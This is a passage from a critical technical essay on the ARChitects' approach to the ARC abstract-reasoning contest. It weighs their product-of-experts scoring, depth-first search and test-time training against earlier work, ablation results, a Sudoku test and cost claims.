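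The theorem thus guarantees an advantage over a view chosen at random, but not over the best view. Suppose there are two possible answers, and two views give the correct one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their divergences are 0.11 and 0.69, averaging 0.40. The ensemble gives the correct answer a probability of 0.75, so its divergence is 0.29, which is better than the average but worse than the first view's 0.11.

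The theorem also doesn't show that multiplying is better than averaging. Multiplying does better in this example, where the ordinary average gives the correct answer only 0.70. But if the second view gives the correct answer 0.01 instead of 0.5, the ensemble falls to 0.23 and the ordinary average only to about 0.46. Heskes had proved the same formula in the 1990s, in *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools*, and he pointed out that an ordinary average also never does worse than the average expert. He also noted a weakness of the product: a single expert that gives an answer zero probability rules it out, whatever probabilities the others give it.

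Franzen and colleagues call the theorem well established and cite Hinton's *Products of Experts* (1999), which attributes the benefit to experts that disagree about data that don't occur. For ARC, this would mean views that agree on the correct grid and make different mistakes about the wrong ones. Whether the model's views behave this way has to be tested by experiment, so the case for the product over the sum rests on the selection tables.

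### The Sudoku test

Franzen and colleagues tried the method on Sudoku to see whether it works outside ARC. They fine-tuned their 3-billion-parameter model, already trained on ARC puzzles, on 128,000 Sudokus. The rules of Sudoku never change, so they left out test-time training. They set the cutoff at 1% and allowed only one guess, because each puzzle has a single solution.

The system solved 53% of 1,000 new Sudoku puzzles. Product scoring chose the correct solution whenever it was among the candidates, so every failure occurred because the search hadn't found the solution in any view. Sudoku suits a method that generates candidates and then scores them. The model may need to work out much of the puzzle internally to fill in the first empty cell, and it can't correct that cell later. A finished grid is far easier to judge, because any mistake repeats a digit in a row, column or box.

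The 2025 paper compares the 53% with the less than 3% that leading language models achieved on what it calls comparable benchmarks. Those models had not been specially trained on 128,000 Sudokus, and the benchmark it cites, Sudoku-Bench, uses variants of the game with changed rules. The perfect selection rate is more informative, but a few lines of ordinary code can check a Sudoku answer. ARC answers can't be checked this way, and on ARC the program did not choose the correct grid in about 6% of the tasks where the search had found it.

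## New ideas or engineering: the authors' claims and their measurements

### What the team claims as its own

The ARChitects' main claim to originality concerns augmentation. Earlier contestants had used rotated and recoloured puzzles as extra training data. Franzen and colleagues write that their method goes further by also transforming the puzzles when the model generates and ranks answers. They call their depth-first search "custom" and stress that a single model both proposes and judges the candidates.

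The ARChitects also describe the combination's results in the 2024 paper as "greater than the sum of its parts". They say this is because the steps depend on each other. Scoring needs good candidates from the search, the search needs a well-trained model and a simple encoding, and everything needs the augmentations.

Franzen and colleagues are more modest in the 2025 paper, where they write that the method "builds on familiar techniques" (data augmentation, Bayesian modelling and product-of-experts scoring), which they tailored to ARC-like puzzles. Their broader lesson is to look for changes that preserve a problem's meaning and to make the model's answers consistent across them. For problems in ordinary language, they suggest rewording the text instead of rotating a grid, but they haven't tested this.

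### Precedents

Test-time training clearly came from others, but the 2024 paper cites none of its 20 references as earlier work on the technique. One of them, *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024), describes Jack Cole's team, MindsAI, as the leading ARC team and as an advocate of transduction with test-time training. Franzen and colleagues could have cited it to give that credit, but they cite it only as the source of the ARC-Heavy puzzles.

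In their 2025 paper, they corrected the omission by crediting Sun and colleagues (2020) with introducing test-time training, Cole with first suggesting it for ARC, and Akyürek and colleagues with making it popular. ARC Prize gives much the same history and says Cole and Mohamed Osman first used test-time training on ARC in 2023.

The augmentations weren't new either. Cole and Osman's *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* lists the same three kinds for its own test-time training: rotations and reflections, colour permutations, and reordered examples.

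Other teams also combined answers from several views. Cole and Osman call their version AIRV ("augment, inference, reverse augmentation and vote"). The program transforms the puzzle, runs the model on it, reverses the transformation and submits the grids that come up most often. With their fully trained model, AIRV raised the score on the private set from 5% to 13%, and test-time training then raised it to 39%. An early version of their system won the 2023 contest. But they published this description in June 2025 and don't say when they began voting across views, so it doesn't establish that they did so before the ARChitects.

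*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) described a similar vote in the same month as the ARChitects' first paper. The model answers each transformed puzzle under two orders of the examples. The program keeps up to three of the most frequent grids for each transformation, then picks two from all of these by a second vote. Any single transformation gave mediocre answers, and transposition gave the worst, but the vote did almost as well as a perfect selector would have with the same candidates. The paper also cites Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, who had found that transposing and rotating puzzles helps produce extra candidates.

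These votes count how often the model generates a grid, so a grid that appears in only one of 16 views gets one vote. With product scoring, the model assesses every candidate in every view, including the views in which it generated something else. A grid that appeared in only one view can still win if the model gives it a fair probability in all the other 15. Neither MindsAI nor Akyürek and colleagues describe doing this, so product scoring is the part of the method most likely to be the team's own addition to work on ARC, although the mathematics is older.

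Franzen and colleagues compare the product of the probabilities with their sum, maximum and minimum, but not with a vote that counts how often each grid appeared across the views. How much the product improves on a vote is therefore unknown.

The depth-first search has a precedent in Stahlberg and Byrne's work on translation, though their search kept only the single most probable answer. Neither of the team's papers cites that work.

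### What each step adds

For the 2025 paper, the team added the parts of its method one at a time and measured the score on all 400 public evaluation tasks after each step.

| Step | What the program does | 3B model | 8B model | Gain for 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Draws two random answers after the first training | 14.9% | 18.3% | |
| Test-time training | Also trains on the task's example pairs | 40.9% | 44.5% | 26.2 points |
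| 16 augmented samples | Draws one answer in each of 16 views and submits the two most probable | 52.9% | 62.5% | 18.0 |
| Product scoring | Ranks those answers by the product over 16 new views | 59.5% | 67.6% | 5.1 |
| Depth-first search | Generates the candidates by search with a 9% cutoff | 61.4% | 71.6% | 4.0 |

Test-time training and the 16 augmented samples account for 44.2 of the 53.3 points gained with the larger model (83%), and for 82% of the gain with the smaller one. These two steps also have the closest precedents. The scoring rule and the search, which are more distinctively the team's work, together add the larger model's other 9.1 points, or about 36 tasks.

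These shares depend on the order of the steps. The same paper's comparison of search methods makes it possible to add the last two in either order:

| Candidates from | Chosen by highest probability in any view | Chosen by product |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy sampling | 63.3% | 67.6% |
| Depth-first search, 9% cutoff | 63.5% | 71.6% |

Compared with greedy sampling without product scoring, the search alone adds 0.2 points and product scoring alone adds 4.3. Together they add 8.3 points, more than the 4.5 expected from summing their separate effects. This supports the claim that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts, at least for these two parts. The likely reason is that the search supplies more correct grids but also more wrong ones, so a good selection rule is needed to benefit from the search.

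The team didn't report a similar comparison for test-time training, which would need a run with every step except that one. Cole and Osman added voting first, which gained 8 points, and then test-time training, which gained 26. The ARChitects added test-time training first, and sampling across views then gained 18 points. The systems differ too much for a direct comparison, but the figures suggest that several views help more once the model has adapted to the puzzle.

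The third row of the stepwise table also combines two changes. The program draws 16 answers instead of two, and it draws them from different views. A test with 16 answers from a single view would have shown how much of the 18-point gain comes from the extra attempts alone.

Augmentation during training doesn't appear as a separate step because both rounds of training already include it. Akyürek and colleagues measured its effect using a model with 1 billion parameters and 80 of the public tasks. The model solved 29 tasks with test-time training, but 13 when that training left out transformed puzzles. This result supports the ARChitects' view that test-time training depends on augmentation. In the same experiments, the model solved 22 tasks when all tasks shared one set of LoRA matrices, compared with 29 when each task had its own set. The ARChitects saw only a slight gain in 2024 when they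 added a separate round of training for each task to their shared round.

The baseline also includes the choice of base model, the compact encoding and the long first training, so the table doesn't show their separate effects. They may matter as much as the steps it does measure. Akyürek and colleagues reached 53.0% on the public tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model, separate test-time training for each task and voting across views. At a comparable stage, before adding product scoring or the search, the ARChitects had reached 62.5%. This 9.5-point lead is slightly larger than the 9.1 points those two steps added. Its cause is unclear because the two systems differ in base model, text format and training data, but these differences are mostly matters of engineering.

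Scores alone also understate the value of speed. Beam search with four beams matches the depth-first search at 71.6%, but takes 71 hours and 39 minutes on an RTX 4090, while the depth-first search takes 20 hours and 50 minutes. For 100 tasks, beam search would need about 18 hours and depth-first search a little over five. The contest allowed 12 hours on slower hardware. Akyürek and colleagues couldn't enter their system in the Kaggle contest because it needed about 12 hours for 100 tasks on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. The ARChitects ran a model of the same size, with a similar method, on two T4s.

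### Hidden ability or new learning

The team's one general claim about language models is that they often already have the necessary reasoning ability. Franzen and colleagues describe the challenge as "creating conditions that allow these capabilities to emerge". They cite studies by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that models can detect their mistakes but be unable to correct them, and research that traces apparent reasoning failures to how a tokenizer splits text.

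Some of their measurements fit this thesis. The last three steps in the table don't change the model's weights, yet they raise the score from 44.5% to 71.6%. With the cutoff at 0.5%, the search finds the correct grid in 83.5% of tasks. The trained model therefore gives the correct grid a noticeable probability in far more tasks than two random samples would solve.

The thesis is about what the model could do before it was trained on puzzles, but the table doesn't include a score for the original Minitron model. The table's baseline of 18.3% comes after 98 hours of training on an H100, and the largest single gain comes from a second round of training. The training may have brought out an ability the model already had or created a new one.

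Cole and Osman take the second view, arguing in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* that the network and the training algorithm together create the new abstractions that a puzzle requires. Some of their results favour this explanation. Voting and test-time training raised the score of a medium-sized model with their full puzzle training from 5% to 39%. The same methods raised the score of a larger model with about a tenth of that training from 10% to only 26%. Training on puzzles seems to have mattered more than the size of the model. However, Cole and Osman also suggest that test-time training corrects small slips by a model that has already found the rule, which is close to what the ARChitects believe.

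ARC Prize offers a third explanation, in which test-time training recombines many previously acquired, specialised building blocks into a new solution. The stepwise table fits all three explanations.

Small networks with no language training provide some outside evidence. ARC Prize (2025) reports that Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, with only 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Isaac Liao's CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and trains from scratch on each puzzle it solves, reached 20%. These results show that training on puzzles can produce considerable skill without reasoning ability learned from text, but not that this happened in the ARChitects' model. A more direct test would be to put an untrained copy of the same network through the team's complete procedure. If it did nearly as well as the original, the thesis would be doubtful.

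### The organisers' judgement

ARC Prize set up the contest to find out whether artificial general intelligence needs new ideas. In its technical report, ARC Prize credits the ARChitects with "novel augmentations" and a new way of selecting answers by their stability under those augmentations. The ARChitects' 2024 paper was a runner-up in a competition meant to reward new concepts regardless of score, where Li and colleagues won first prize and Akyürek and colleagues won second.

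The praise for the selection method is easier to defend than the praise for the augmentations. MindsAI used the same kinds of transformation, and Franzen and colleagues describe augmentation as common in earlier contests. Their contribution was to use it more widely.

The organisers' report also lists the ARChitects among the top teams that combined transduction with induction, which is probably wrong. Neither of the team's papers describes a part that writes programs, and their model couldn't have written ordinary code because its 64 tokens include no brackets or operators. Elsewhere the same report classes the entry under test-time training for transductive models, which agrees with the team's own account. The report puts the best results from either approach alone at around 40%, but if the team's account is complete, transduction alone reached 53.5%.

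The organisers nevertheless concluded that "new ideas are still needed to build AGI". They argued that no solution yet existed, since nobody had reached 85% in five months of intense effort, despite a $600,000 grand prize for doing so. o3-preview soon weakened this argument considerably by passing 85% in December 2024, although it used far more computing power than the contest allowed.

A year later, ARC Prize wrote that better engineering was now the main thing needed to raise accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 to the grand-prize level, but that reaching the required efficiency still called for new science and ideas. This distinction suits the ARChitects' work better. ARC Prize gave the team's 2025 paper one of eight honourable mentions.

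### Later use

NVARC, which won the 2025 contest, built directly on the method. According to ARC Prize, it used artificial training data and combined an improved "Architects-style" model with components from the Tiny Recursive Model. These additions make its score a poor measure of how well the original method would have done alone.

The ARChitects changed more than NVARC did. The diffusion model in their 2025 entry takes account of the grid's two dimensions and doesn't write its answer token by token. The original depth-first search depends on generating tokens in a fixed order, so it doesn't carry over directly to such a model. The team kept its scoring from several perspectives, which suggests that the selection method is more general than the search, since it needs only a model that can score a finished grid.

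Some systems that don't treat the puzzle as text also still use test-time training and voting. *Language-Guided Abstraction for Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a vision model that learns from verbal descriptions of rules during its initial training. For each new puzzle, the program discards the language components, fine-tunes a small part of the network on the example pairs and chooses an answer by vote.

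### The cost per task

Franzen and colleagues also emphasise how cheap their method is, at about 2 cents per task. The full run on 400 tasks, including test-time training, took 20 hours and 50 minutes. The 2025 paper assumes a rental price of 36 cents an hour for an RTX 4090, which brings the total to $7.50, or 1.9 cents per task, so the arithmetic is correct.

The figure excludes the 98 hours of initial training on an H100, nearly five times as many GPU hours as the run itself. At the rental price of an RTX 4090, those hours would cost about $35, or almost 9 cents for each of the 400 tasks. The real addition would be larger because an H100 is much more powerful and costs more to rent. But the initial training is a one-off expense, so its cost per task would fall if the same model were used to solve more puzzles.

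The 2025 paper compares its 2 cents per task with $17 for OpenAI's o3. Neither figure includes the cost of training the model, so the comparison is fair as a measure of the cost of answering. But o3 is a general-purpose model, whereas the ARChitects' model can only read and write coloured grids.
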